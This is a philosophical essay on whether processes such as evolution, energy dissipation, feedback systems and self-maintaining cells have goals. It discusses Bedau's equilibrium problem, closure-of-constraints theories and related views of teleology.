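One of his examples shows how selection can produce a very improbable result without being directed toward it. A flask holds two or three billion bacteria of a strain that cannot grow without histidine, an amino acid. By chance mutation, twenty or thirty of them resist the antibiotic streptomycin. When the experimenter adds the drug, only these survive, and within hours they have multiplied to several billion. The experimenter then moves them to a plate that contains streptomycin but no histidine. Most cannot reproduce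 there, but about a hundred have a second mutation that lets them grow without histidine. The odds of one cell acquiring both mutations at once are about four in ten million billion.

A different drug would have led to a different result, so someone who saw only the final colonies would be wrong to suppose that the bacteria had been heading for this combination all along. The experimenter may have had a destination in mind, but the colonies would have been the same if the same substances had reached the bacteria by accident in the same order.

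### A trend with good figures

Body size is a clearer test than progress, because people who disagree about what is valuable can still agree on a measurement. Jonathan Payne and colleagues reported in 2009 that the maximum size of living things has increased by about sixteen orders of magnitude, or ten million billion times, since life first appeared in the fossil record. Most of the increase came in two bursts, one after complex cells appeared and the other after large many-celled organisms appeared. In 2015 Noel Heim and colleagues published measurements for 17,208 genera of marine animals from the past 542 million years. Average volume had grown 150-fold and maximum volume more than 100,000-fold, while minimum volume had fallen less than tenfold.

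The maximum size of animals can rise even if nothing favours large size. Suppose 1,024 lineages all start at the smallest size at which an animal can live. At each step, half of the lineages of every size double and the other half halve, except that lineages already at the minimum stay there instead of halving. After ten steps, one lineage has doubled every time and is 1,024 times its original size, but the most common size is still the minimum, with 252 lineages. The maximum has risen even though increases and decreases were equally likely above the minimum. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained the growth of complexity in much this way in the 1990s.

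Heim and colleagues found that drift from a small starting size could not account for the marine figures. Much of the increase occurred because groups of larger animals split into more new genera than groups of smaller ones. So this trend probably had a systematic cause, but it still has no identifiable goal, because the figures would fit equally well if marine evolution were aiming at the blue whale, at something larger that has yet to appear, or at nothing.

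A plateau would not settle whether evolution has a destination either. The maximum size of land mammals increased rapidly after the dinosaurs died out, then levelled off about forty million years ago. A limit on food or space would produce the same curve even if evolution had no destination.

Complexity is harder to measure, and it also decreases in some lineages. Huxley mentions *Lernaea*, a parasite whose adult is limbless and wormlike, though it belongs to a group of active animals with many limbs. Its lineage became simpler, but Huxley points out that it did not return to any earlier stage of that group.

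Few of the people who have thought that evolution was leading up to intelligence have said the same of large body size, although the evidence for that trend is stronger. This suggests that the trend alone does not explain their view. They have chosen which trend matters, usually because they think intelligence is worth having. Step 5 of the argument, that whoever names an end has added a judgement of worth, describes these people fairly well. It does not follow that naming an end requires such a judgement, since one of Nagel's laws, if it existed, would identify a destination without one.

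### Life as a way of using up energy

In one modern account, the purpose of life follows from physics alone. The second law of thermodynamics is, roughly, that concentrated energy tends to spread out. Energy reaches Earth as concentrated sunlight, and almost the same amount leaves as diffuse heat. Living things speed up this conversion, so, on this account, that may be their purpose.

The account has some evidence behind it. Eric Schneider and James Kay, who proposed a version of it in 1994, cited measurements taken from the air over sites in Oregon. A quarry degraded 62% of the net radiation it received, and a 400-year-old forest degraded 90%. In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England derived a minimum cost for copying. If something copies itself at a rate *g*, and its copies fall back into their ingredients at a rate δ, then

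entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(*g*/δ),

where entropy measures how far energy has spread out, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If copying happens a million times as often as its exact reverse, each copy must produce at least 13.8 units. Anything that copies itself quickly and lastingly has to dissipate energy.

But the fact that organisms must dissipate a minimum amount of energy does not make dissipation their purpose. A bakery must burn some fuel to make bread, and nobody concludes that it exists to burn fuel. The equation is just as true if organisms dissipate energy in order to persist. In *First Principles*, Spencer had described an animal as always losing its motive power and always renewing it with food. The animal eats, uses the energy to move and repair itself, and so remains able to eat again. A complete record of its meals and body heat will fit both the claim that it stays alive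 in order to dissipate energy and the claim that it dissipates energy in order to stay alive. Although the lineage as a whole does not move in a cycle, this part of every organism's life does, so the original argument applies to it in full.

We can test whether dissipation is the goal without making a value judgement. A hibernating dormouse lets its temperature fall and burns very little fuel for months, which would be odd if dissipation were the goal. A defender of this view can reply that a dormouse alive in spring will dissipate more in the long run than one that burned its fat by Christmas. That is true, but the reply explains hibernation by survival, and the history of selection supports the same explanation. Hibernation spread because dormice that saved energy in winter left more young. If two dormice raised equally many young and one lost more heat, natural selection would not favour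 that one. This evidence suggests that dissipation is mostly a by-product or a means.

The defender may then say that dissipation is the purpose of life on the planet as a whole, whatever individual animals are built to do. The forest figures would fit this claim, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, in which trees lose water through the pores that let in carbon dioxide, and evaporation carries off heat. Inferring a purpose from the figures requires the premise that whatever the second law favours is a goal. But the state it finally favours is one in which nothing more can happen. Russell, in an earlier chapter of *Religion and Science*, called the slow diffusion of energy a trend "downward", while enthusiasts for dissipation describe the same trend as upward.

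Some of them have applied the idea to artificial intelligence. Effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, set out its principles online in 2022. It invokes a "will of the universe", a thermodynamic bias towards civilisations that are better at finding and using free energy, and urges people to go along with it. Even if the bias exists, Moore's objection applies, because the advice also depends on judging the favoured futures to be good. An inevitable future would not need supporters, so if this one does, people still have to judge whether it deserves them.

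The computer scientist Richard Sutton was more careful in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He described a sequence of cosmic stages in which dust gives rise to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and life now to designed machines. He argued that power will inevitably pass to AI or to people enhanced by it, but added that people can choose whether to take pride in the machines as their offspring or be horrified because they are not human. He preferred pride. Sutton thus separated his forecast from his value judgement, and someone who accepts the whole sequence can still reject his attitude to its latest stage.

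### If value is part of the explanation

All of these objections treat value as something observers bring to a history that has none of its own. In *Mind and Cosmos*, Nagel argues instead that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks, and that people can recognise this. He then suggests that value may help to explain why life exists. Without living things, nothing could go well or badly for anyone, and he proposes that life exists partly because it is a necessary condition of value.

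If this is true, Russell's joke is much weaker, because a development could be an advance even though no amoeba could say so. The value would belong to the process, and the observer would discover it, as a botanist discovers what is good for a plant.

Nagel's reply does not remove the observer's judgement, however. Suppose physicists found that nature was biased towards chemical paths leading to nervous systems. They could report this bias without making a value judgement. To report a bias towards value, they would already have to know that creatures with nervous systems make the world better, or at least make it possible for things to matter. Moore, who also thought that goodness was real, would have called this an independent ethical judgement. So the argument's conclusion holds for Nagel's full theory, in which the destination is value, but not for the more modest version, in which it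 is a kind of organism.

Neither theory has much evidence behind it yet. Russell remarked that if the purpose of the universe is to evolve mind, it has been "rather incompetent in having produced so little in such a long time." This is evidence against a strong bias towards mind, but a weak one could easily have gone unnoticed. The history of life on Earth cannot show whether such a bias exists, because anyone who studies that history must live on a planet where minds evolved, whether or not that was likely. A count of how often life has begun on other planets would be better evidence, if chemists could also calculate how often it should begin without any bias.

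## The marble and the pendulum: does returning to a state make it a goal?

Life on Earth has evolved only once, so nobody can disturb its course and see whether it returns. Smaller systems are easier to test. If a process returns to the same state after every disturbance, that state looks like its goal. An observer could identify it by watching, without judging whether it was worth reaching.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to define purpose in roughly this way. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. They proposed studying any object, living or not, by its inputs and outputs, ignoring how it is built. They called its behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal".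 A goal, in their sense, is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else, as a torpedo does when it hits a ship.

They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but defended it by arguing that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, since someone who lifts a glass of water chooses to drink, not which muscles to contract. But that choice happens inside the person, and their method was supposed to exclude internal processes.

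They were more precise about negative feedback, in which an object corrects its behaviour according to its remaining distance from the goal. A target-seeking torpedo and the hand with the glass both work like this. In patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. These patients are still trying to drink, so a goal can't simply be whatever state the behaviour arrives at.

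Rosenblueth and colleagues also mentioned a cyclical process, the running of a clock. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement is not purposeful on this definition because it has no final condition to reach. A process that only repeats would therefore have no goal for an observer to identify.

### Persistence and plasticity

The philosopher Ernest Nagel (not Thomas Nagel, who proposed teleological laws) worked on a similar approach for years and restated it in lectures at Columbia University in 1977. He named two marks of a goal-directed system, persistence and plasticity. A system is persistent if it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise carry it away from a certain state, and plastic if it can reach that state by different routes or from different starting points.

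Nagel preferred these marks to the kind of inner programme Mayr described, because people recognise goal-directed behaviour without being able to inspect any programme. Suppes (1980) agreed in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*. Okasha objects in *Goal attributions in biology* that Nagel confused what makes a process goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. The objection seems right, but an observer still needs some way to tell what the goal of a cycle is.

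Nagel's main example was the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. In Bedau's simplified version, the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks, the proportion of water rises, so the kidneys remove more and the muscles release less. When it sweats, both rates change in the opposite direction. The system is persistent because it offsets each disturbance, and plastic because it can restore the level from above or below, by large or small corrections.

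The level never settles at exactly 90%. A chart over several days would show an irregular cycle. The two marks would single out the level between the peaks and troughs that every correction restores. The observer doesn't need to think 90% is a good level, or even know what blood is for. If the test worked this well everywhere, step 5 of the argument would be false for any process that someone can disturb.

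### The equilibrium problem

Bedau objects that things without goals also pass the test. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any side and any height, and it returns if someone flicks it away, so its behaviour is both plastic and persistent. A pendulum disturbed by gusts of wind behaves the same way, because friction eventually brings it to rest at the lowest point. Hardly anyone thinks that the marble or the pendulum is trying to get there. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem.

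He also includes a frictionless pendulum, whose steady state is the swinging itself. If someone pushes it, it keeps swinging, but more or less widely than before. The test therefore selects the whole cycle, if it selects anything, because the pendulum passes through the left end, the bottom and the right end on every swing, and no disturbance singles out one of them. Friction would single out the bottom, but only because the pendulum would eventually stop there.

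The same problem arises with the miner's routine. If flu keeps him in bed for a week, he goes back to working, eating and sleeping afterwards. His return to this routine shows that it is stable, but not which part of it is his reason for keeping it up.

One response is to accept that marbles and pendulums have goals. Nagel himself rejected this, because nearly every process would then count as goal-directed and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that this response would assign the wrong goals to faulty systems. For example, if diseased kidneys held the blood steadily at 94% water, then 94% would be their goal, and they would not be faulty.

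Another response is that a persistent and plastic system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it maintains. This would bring the observer's opinion back in, much as step 5 requires, and Bedau gives three reasons against it. First, it implies that goal-directed systems would not exist without humans. Second, it implies that undiscovered organisms would have no goals, since nobody cares what they are doing. Third, people can care about a state without making it a goal. A gambler with money on the marble may badly want it to reach the bottom, but that doesn't make the marble any more goal-directed.

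AI alignment researchers have met the same problem. *The ground of optimization* proposes that an optimising process moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances. The marble fits this definition. *Defining optimization* discusses such cases under the heading "Attractors as boring optimization" and suggests that people are interested in optimisation because it is unusual, surprising or impressive. That may well explain why they ignore the marble, but a definition that included these criteria would face Bedau's objections, since how impressive a process looks depends on who is watching.

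### Attempts to exclude the marble

Most defenders of the behavioural approach have looked for an extra condition that blood meets and marbles don't. Nagel suggested that independent variables must govern a goal-directed system, meaning that the value of one does not determine the value of another. If any two independent variables are enough, this excludes the marble and the simple pendulum. But it lets in a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with temperature, and one hanging from a rising balloon, where gravity weakens slightly with height. Most real pendulums would qualify too, since forces such as air resistance affect them.

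Changes in temperature don't help bring the rubber pendulum back, so perhaps the independent variables must be restoring forces, as the kidneys and muscles are. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism pull the bob back independently of each other, and the pendulum still has no goal. Requiring the forces to be coordinated would exclude this pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, which the theory was meant to fit, because each responds only to the water in the blood.

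Nagel's condition could instead mean that the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring forces. That excludes all these pendulums, but it also excludes blood, because a working system matches its corrections to its disturbances. Nagel therefore made an exception for any match that the system brings about. He had in mind the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. The match between the arms' position and the engine's speed depends on how the machine is put together and not on the laws of nature alone, because the arms can take any position at any speed if someone disconnects the governor. But the marble's return also depends on how its system is put together, since the marble no longer rolls back if someone smashes the bowl.

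The last condition Bedau considers is that the link between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. To test it, he imagines a steel bob on a rubber band, hanging from the bob of another pendulum in a chamber without gravity. A distant waterfall powers an electromagnet below the steel bob. The temperature in the chamber, and so the length of the rubber band, depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The link in this system is very indirect, but the system is still a pendulum.

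This example seems less decisive than the others, because the traffic on the bridge doesn't respond to the position of the bob, whereas the kidneys do respond to the water level. A defender could require a separate signal that registers the error and controls the correction, which is close to what Rosenblueth and colleagues meant by feedback. The marble has no such signal. Bedau says in a note that definitions based on feedback loops face similar problems, but doesn't work them out there. Even if this requirement solved the problem, an observer would usually have to look inside the system to check it, and the approach was attractive because watching from outside would be enough.

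Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, offers a more recent repair, interpreting a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves into from anywhere in a surrounding region. "Far from equilibrium" means, roughly, that the system needs a continuing supply of energy. A marble at rest needs none, so on this definition it has no goal. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) questions the energy requirement because it also excludes Lenia, a computer simulation with no explicit energy variable, even though Lenia's lifelike patterns meet many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness.

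The restriction may also include too many systems. The pendulum of a grandfather clock draws energy from a falling weight, and after a nudge it returns to its usual width of swing. It seems to satisfy Heylighen's definition better than the frictionless pendulum satisfied Nagel's. But the attractor is again the complete swing, so we still can't say that the clock is aiming at the left end or the right.

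Rosenblueth and colleagues had already restricted purpose to "active" behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy. A marble flicked up the side of a bowl gets its energy from the person who flicked it, so its behaviour doesn't qualify. But they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, and a vulture soaring in search of a carcass surely has a goal.

Other theorists require a system to sustain itself, for example through closure of constraints. The marble does nothing to maintain the bowl.

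### Benefit as the missing ingredient

Bedau thinks all such conditions fail because they concern how a system works. In his view, the marble and the pendulum lack goals because their behaviour is of no value to anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine, but a marble can roll around a bowl without benefiting anyone.

To test this diagnosis, he adds a benefit without changing how the marble moves. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance consists of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The organ works because the animal stays upright when the marble is at the bottom. He also imagines people who put a marble in a bowl on a surface to find out how steady the surface is. In both cases the marble obeys the same laws as before, but now it has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system.

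Bedau argues that the complexity the animal and the people add to the system doesn't explain the difference. A solar system is complicated too, and it could contain something like a marble in a bowl without the marble or the solar system having a goal.

Bedau doesn't discuss the fact that the measuring instrument's users learn as much about the surface when the marble keeps rolling about as when it lies still. So their goal is to learn about the surface, not to reach the state identified by persistence and plasticity.

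Benefit can also distinguish one stage of a cycle from the others. Suppose the mining company hangs a pendulum so that it taps a bell at the left end of each swing, and the miners pace their work by the sound. The right end and the bottom matter only because the bob has to pass through them to get back to the bell. An observer could learn this by finding out how the miners use the pendulum and what they get from it, even if the observer dislikes the sound.

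Bedau comes closest to step 5 here. An observer who follows him has to establish what is good, and for whom, before calling a state a goal. But, as with water and the plant, the state has to be good for the creature or the user, whatever the observer thinks of it, and it doesn't have to be morally good.

Bedau's theory, however, leaves open what values are. He quotes the philosopher J. Baird Callicott, who holds that observers project value onto nature through their feelings, and that without consciousness there would be no good or evil. Bedau accepts that someone who holds this view might have to say that observers project goals too. Step 5 would then be much harder to resist. Bedau's theory excludes projected goals only if plants and animals really do have interests of their own, as he thinks they do.

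It also competes with the idea that functions are selected effects. In other work, Bedau imagines a lifeless world where crystals undergo natural selection. Some of their features would have spread because of their effects, but he holds that those features would have no functions, because nothing in that world happens for the sake of anything. Nguyen, who defends Bedau's view in *A Functional Naturalism*, adds a case of function without selection. Chemists will probably one day build a living cell from scratch. Nguyen argues that the part that processes its food will have the function of doing so, although the cell has no ancestors, and would have it even if a confused chemist had meant the part to do something else. Both cases rely on intuitions that someone who already defines function by history can reject. Nguyen also notes that Bedau has since defended an account of life on which the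 crystals would count as alive.

### Goals that benefit nothing

A thermostat may go on heating a house long after the owners have died. It benefits nobody, but it still seems to have the goal of keeping the house at 20 degrees. Bedau allows for such cases in a note. He treats benefit as necessary but not sufficient for a goal, and counts the condition as met if a suitable person believed or intended the system to be of value, as the owners did when they bought the thermostat.

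Nguyen considers a man whose torturers will never let him go and whose life is no longer worth living. His heart still has the function of pumping blood, although each beat prolongs his suffering. Following Bedau, Nguyen answers that a function has to provide some good, not the best outcome overall, and that staying alive is still some good even when other things outweigh it.

This answer makes the theory easier to defend but less useful to an observer. Nguyen also discusses animals that breed once and then die because their adrenal glands release lethal amounts of hormones during mating. The hormones break down protein and presumably help to sustain the effort of reproducing. Nguyen counts reproduction among the animal's own interests, so the glands are doing something good for it even though they kill it. But if survival and reproduction both count as good for the animal, an observer can't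 tell from what is good for it which one is the goal of its last weeks.

Harder cases involve people who act against their own interests. Someone may pick at a scab until it bleeds, without thinking this worthwhile and knowing the scab will heal more slowly, yet picking it off is clearly their goal. Bedau could say that picking brings a moment's relief, or that anyone who aims at something already treats it as good in some way. But if wanting something is enough to make it count as valuable, the theory only requires that somebody wants the goal, and an observer has to find out what that person wants.

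Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues instead that the behavioural definitions leave out the agent to whom a goal must belong. Makers and users give machines their purposes, on this view, while organisms have purposes of their own. Bedau's two marbles can't show whether he or Nahas is right, because the animal with the organ of balance and the person with the instrument are agents as well as beneficiaries, while the solar system is neither. The scab-picker is an agent who gets little or no benefit, which seems to favour Nahas.

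Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, think goal-directed activity is the kind that can go wrong. Blood should clot at a wound, but it can clot inside a healthy artery, or too late, or not at all. One reason is that platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen rather than to the injury itself. Collagen is a protein that an injury usually exposes. By contrast, it's hard to see what would count as a mistake by the marble.

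Hill and colleagues insist that standards of success and failure need not involve value judgements, and that biologists can study them by observation. They also deny that every goal serves survival, since some animals sacrifice themselves. But their standard is how well or badly a living thing gets on in its environment, which is close to what Bedau means by its good. They seem to disagree with him more about whether to call this standard a value than about what the marble lacks.

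### Is the account circular?

Bedau explains a thing's goal by what is good for it. Many philosophers, perhaps beginning with Aristotle, have explained what is good for a thing by its natural function or end. Accepting both explanations is circular. Water would be a goal of the plant's roots because it is good for the plant, and it would be good for the plant because taking in water is part of what a plant is for.

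Bedau has three replies. His theory of goals doesn't require this theory of value, and there are others. Even with this one, the circularity might disappear once both theories were worked out in detail. And if it didn't, the two theories together could still be informative, because people understand "goal" and "good" separately and can learn how they are connected.

The last reply is reasonable as a defence of the theory, but it doesn't help someone trying to identify a goal. A traveller who is told correctly that the inn is opposite the church, and the church opposite the inn, still needs independent evidence of where one is to find the other. So an observer who wants to use Bedau's theory has to rely on his first reply and get an account of the good from somewhere else.

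Such an account might change which things have goals. If only pleasure and the absence of pain are good, for example, the circularity disappears, but nothing is good for a plant, so its roots have no goal. The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler have argued that claims about what is good for organisms that feel nothing are arbitrary without some explanation of what makes it good for them. Nguyen replies that defenders of the value theory may disagree about that explanation, and that critics would have to show that every possible version is arbitrary. This reply protects the theory from refutation, but an observer with two candidate goals would still need to know which version to use.

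## The water cycle and the living cell: can a loop have an end of its own?

A living cell makes its own container, whereas a marble does nothing to maintain the bowl it rolls in. The cell's enzymes, the proteins that speed up its chemical reactions, help to produce the fatty molecules of its membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their ingredients from drifting apart, so if either the enzymes or the membrane failed, the other would soon fail too.

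Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that a loop of this kind has the goal of keeping itself in existence. In their view, the water cycle has no goal, even though it is also a loop, in which clouds feed rivers, rivers feed the sea and the sea feeds the clouds.

This is probably the most serious challenge to the argument about cycles. If Mossio and Bich are right, an observer can find out what a circular process is for by tracing how its parts depend on one another, without judging any part better than the rest.

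### From constraints to closure

The theory starts from the idea of a constraint, a structure that channels a process and comes out of it unchanged. A sloping plank is a constraint on a ball's fall because it makes the ball travel sideways as well as down, and the ball leaves it unchanged. An enzyme that splits sugar molecules is also a constraint. It brings about a reaction that would hardly happen without it, then releases the pieces and is ready for the next molecule.

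Whether something counts as unchanged depends on the period considered. *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015) defines a constraint as something that acts on a process and has some feature that stays the same over the relevant period. The plank will rot in a few years and the enzyme may last only hours, but neither change matters while the ball is rolling or the sugar is splitting. Over a longer period, something has to replace the enzyme. If the system's other constraints produce the replacement, the dependence can form a loop.

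In a simplified cell, the loop works like this:

1. The membrane holds the cell's ingredients together. It is a constraint on the reactions inside, because it limits where molecules can go and those reactions leave it in place.
2. The membrane's molecules degrade, so it would fall apart if the cell did not make new ones.
3. Enzymes channel the reactions that make the new molecules. They don't turn into membrane themselves.
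4. The enzymes degrade as well. The cell can build new ones only while the membrane keeps the necessary ingredients inside.

The membrane and the enzymes therefore depend on each other, although neither is made from the other. The general form of this arrangement is called closure of constraints, in which each constraint depends on at least one other for its production or repair and helps maintain that other one, directly or through further constraints.

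The water cycle, by contrast, is a chain of transformations whose last link joins up with its first. A cloud turns into rain and the rain into a river, so by the time the water reaches the river, that part of the cloud is gone. The cloud supplied the river's water but did not channel its flow. The shape of the land mostly does that, and the cycle does not maintain that shape; if anything, the rain wears the mountains down.

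The water cycle is more than a chain of transformations, because a river maintains the bed that channels it. The bed constrains the flow, since it hardly changes in the time a litre of water takes to reach the sea, and over the centuries the river cuts and clears it. But the bed is only one structure, not a set of structures that maintain one another.

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno had already excluded the water cycle on similar grounds in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009). They were replying to the philosopher Michael Ruse, who had used the cycle to argue that circular causes are not enough to give anything a function. They argued that the water cycle might well maintain itself, but it does not produce different structures that contribute to its upkeep in different ways.

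### The whole loop as the end

Mossio and Bich call the cell's continued existence its goal because the cell's activity explains why it still exists. In their words, "biological systems are what they do." Mossio and colleagues present the theory as consistent with Larry Wright's formula, by which a heart is there because it pumps blood. If it stopped pumping, the animal would die and the heart with it. Unlike an explanation by selected effects, which appeals to past natural selection, this explanation concerns only the present animal. If a chemist built a cell, as Nguyen imagines, it would therefore have a goal from its first day.

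Wright's formula ran into a problem in the miner's camp because it made work and supper each the function of the other. It gives the same kind of result for the cell, where the enzymes are for the membrane and the membrane is for the enzymes, but here the theorists readily accept both statements. Every part serves the others, and together they serve the continued existence of the system, so no single part or stage is the end.

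Kant had similarly described organisms as things whose parts are causes and effects of one another. But he thought of purpose as a guide that people need when they study organisms, not as something science could find in them. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* observes that the closure theorists, unlike others who want purpose back in biology, try to explain purpose itself as well as use it in explanations.

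*With Kant, Beyond Kant*, which defends the closure theorists against Kant, gives the example of a rare butterfly that is male on one side and female on the other. On Kant's view, an observer needs an idea of what the whole butterfly should be like to call it deformed, and it is unclear where that idea would come from. A closure theorist can instead ask whether the butterfly feeds, flies and repairs itself. The newts that breed while they still have gills would also pass this test, and the theorist would not have to decide which form is the proper one.

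The theory fits a single animal better than it fits a life cycle. Most female octopuses stop eating while they guard their eggs and die at about the time the eggs hatch. Guarding doesn't help maintain the mother, so its purpose is hard to explain on the simplest version of the theory. A defender could treat the mother and her young as one longer-lasting system, which guarding does maintain. The goal would then be the continuation of the octopus line, and neither the egg nor the adult would be the end stage, which is the same answer that the arithmetic of hens and eggs gave.

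### Does this answer the question?

Investigating a cell in the way Mossio and Bich propose doesn't require ranking its parts, so biologists would get the same result whether or not they found membranes interesting. If the theory is correct, the conclusion of the argument about cycles is not true of all circular processes.

But the argument was about which stage a process is for, and the end the theory gives isn't one of the stages. Enzymes and membranes exist side by side and constantly depend on each other, so they aren't really stages like the miner's work, supper and sleep, which come one after another.

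To apply the theory to the camp, we would have to look for constraints, such as the canteen and the bunkhouse. Suppose the miners patch both roofs, and the meals and beds keep them fit enough to do it. The camp might then have closure, and its goal would be to keep itself running. But this wouldn't tell us whether the miner's goal is to eat, with work as the means, or the reverse.

So the theory replaces the original question more than it answers it. This seems right for a cell, because there is no obvious reason to expect one part of a cell to be the purpose of the rest. It is less satisfying for the miner, who could care only about his supper. The upkeep of the camp would then be the wrong answer to a question about him.

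### Why should survival count as success?

Mossio and colleagues think that closure also gives a system norms, or standards that it can meet or fail to meet. The system "must" behave in certain ways, or it would cease to exist. This is true, but a snowman must also stay cold or cease to exist, and no one thinks that a melting snowman has failed to meet a standard. They could reply that a snowman does nothing to keep itself cold, whereas a cell survives partly through its own activity. That is a real difference in what causes survival, but it doesn't explain why survival should count as success.

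García-Valdecasas (2021) makes this complaint at length in *On the naturalisation of teleology*. In one of his examples, molecule A speeds up the production of molecule B, B speeds up that of C, and C speeds up that of A. Given enough raw material, the set keeps making more of itself. He directs the example at autopoiesis, an older theory of life as self-production that the closure theorists built on. But it is at least as awkward for their own theory, because a molecule that speeds up a reaction without being part of the product is what they mean by a constraint.

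García-Valdecasas denies that the three molecules have a goal, because nothing benefits from what they do. The newly made molecules are different from the old ones, and "the set" is only an abstraction. He concludes that a goal requires a beneficiary, as Bedau also held, and that closure does not provide one.

Mossio and colleagues considered a simpler case, a single kind of molecule that helps to make copies of itself. They said it has no functions because it contributes to its own upkeep in only one way. If some of the molecules began to produce a membrane that kept the raw materials in, both the membrane and the original molecules would acquire functions. The loop of three falls between these cases. Each molecule helps to make a different one, but together they produce only more of the same three, and it is unclear from the definition whether that is enough for them to have functions.

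García-Valdecasas also warns against confusing what is necessary for something with what is there for its sake. Hearts are necessary for heart attacks, but nobody thinks that causing heart attacks is their function. The closure theory handles this example quite well, since circulating blood helps maintain the heart and heart attacks do not. His more general point is harder to answer, because someone who thinks that a goal must be good for something will never accept that a loop of causes is enough to establish one.

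He prefers Terrence Deacon's theory of teleodynamics. Deacon notes that self-organising processes tend to use up whatever they run on. He imagines a set of molecules like A, B and C that also gives off a by-product, which assembles into a shell around them. The shell cuts the molecules off from fresh ingredients, so the reactions stop before they have used everything up. Without the by-product, the shell stops growing too. If something later breaks the shell where ingredients are plentiful, the reactions start again and build a new one. According to García-Valdecasas, the intact whole is the beneficiary that the loop alone lacked.

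Unlike the bare loop, the imagined shell protects something. But a sceptic can still ask why staying intact is good for a shell full of molecules if multiplying is not good for the molecules alone. García-Valdecasas anticipates and rejects the charge that his theory assumes benefit instead of explaining it. Either way, his theory would not help anyone rank the stages, because the end it identifies is again the whole system.

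### The candle flame

A candle flame is a good test of these theories, because it partly maintains itself. Its heat turns wax into vapour and keeps the vapour hot enough to burn. It also creates a draught that draws in oxygen and carries away the waste. If someone blows the flame out, all of this stops, and the candle does not relight itself.

In 2009 Mossio and colleagues held that a flame has closure, which they then defined as a circular relation between a large-scale pattern and the small-scale reactions that produce it. They thought this was enough for a goal and for norms. They denied only that the parts of a flame have functions, because its ingredients all produce one result, the flame, and one cannot separate their contributions. In 2014 Mossio and Bich required constraints that act back on the system and treated flames and similar cases as controversial. Bich (2024), in *Organisational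 teleology 2.0*, concluded that flames and similar systems have no goals.

Within fifteen years, a small group of collaborators went from accepting that flames have goals to denying it. They had changed the conditions for having a goal, without learning anything new about candles, partly because the earlier conditions included things that hardly anyone believes have goals. Ernest Nagel's defenders did the same to exclude the marble and the pendulum. This suggests that the theorists' intuitions about which things have goals helped to shape the theory, and someone with different intuitions could reasonably stop at an earlier version. That doesn't make the theory a disguised value judgement, since nobody was judging some stages of combustion to be better than others.

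### Regulation

Bich thought that closure alone explains too little, which is a better reason for the change than excluding flames. A system with only closure runs its processes without adjusting them, and it either survives or doesn't. Real cells control which processes run and when. They break down glucose for energy when their energy is low, not whenever glucose is available. They divide only at certain times, and they never make all their possible proteins at once.

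They manage this by regulation, which Bich describes as constraints acting on other constraints. One example is a kinase, an enzyme that switches other enzymes on or off depending on the signal molecules around it. A plank or a simple enzyme channels a process the same way every time, but a kinase's effect depends on the state of the cell or its surroundings. A flame has no such regulation. It shrinks when the wax runs low, but no part of it could make it burn more slowly beforehand.

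Bich holds that regulation alone does not give a system a goal. He follows the philosopher Hans Jonas, who distinguished serving a purpose from having one. A feedback device such as a thermostat serves a purpose but does not help to maintain the people or the factory that produced it, whereas a cell's regulating enzymes help to maintain the cell that makes them. So closure gives the cell a goal, and regulation lets the cell pursue that goal in different ways as conditions change. Regulation also makes non-fatal mistakes possible, such as the badly timed blood clots that Hill and colleagues discuss, because a system that can respond in several ways can respond in the wrong way and then correct it.

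Bich's revision brings the theory closer to cycles like the miner's. He points out that regulation determines which activity has priority across the whole organism, with feeding coming first for a while, then perhaps rest, growth or reproduction, and that some of these phases follow the cycle of day and night. An experimenter could find out which activity has priority at a given hour, for example by offering a mouse food and a warm nest at opposite ends of a cage, but the result would change over the day. Neither the mouse's preference for food at dusk nor its preference for the nest at dawn would show what its days are for, and on Bich's account eating and sleeping are both ways of staying alive.

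### The water cycle reconsidered

Toepfer (2012), in *Teleology and its constitutive role for biology*, also explains goals by organisation, but sets a weaker condition that the water cycle can meet. He argues that an organism keeps its identity while its matter and form change, and that the constant is the pattern in which its parts depend on one another. Describing purposes picks out the effects that matter to this pattern, and so establishes what belongs to the system.

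Rain, for instance, fills rivers and makes rainbows. Filling rivers is part of the water cycle because it leads to more rain, while rainbows are a by-product. An observer can draw this distinction even if they much prefer rainbows. The drawback is that "purpose" now means little more than having a place in a loop, which is less than most people mean when they ask what something is for. David Oderberg, who discusses the water and rock cycles, also finds purposes in the inorganic world, but he insists that these purposes differ from those of living things.

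Toepfer disagrees with Mossio and Bich about whether the water cycle has an end, but none of them treats the clouds, the rivers or the sea as that end. If Toepfer is right, the analysis identifies the whole cycle as the end.

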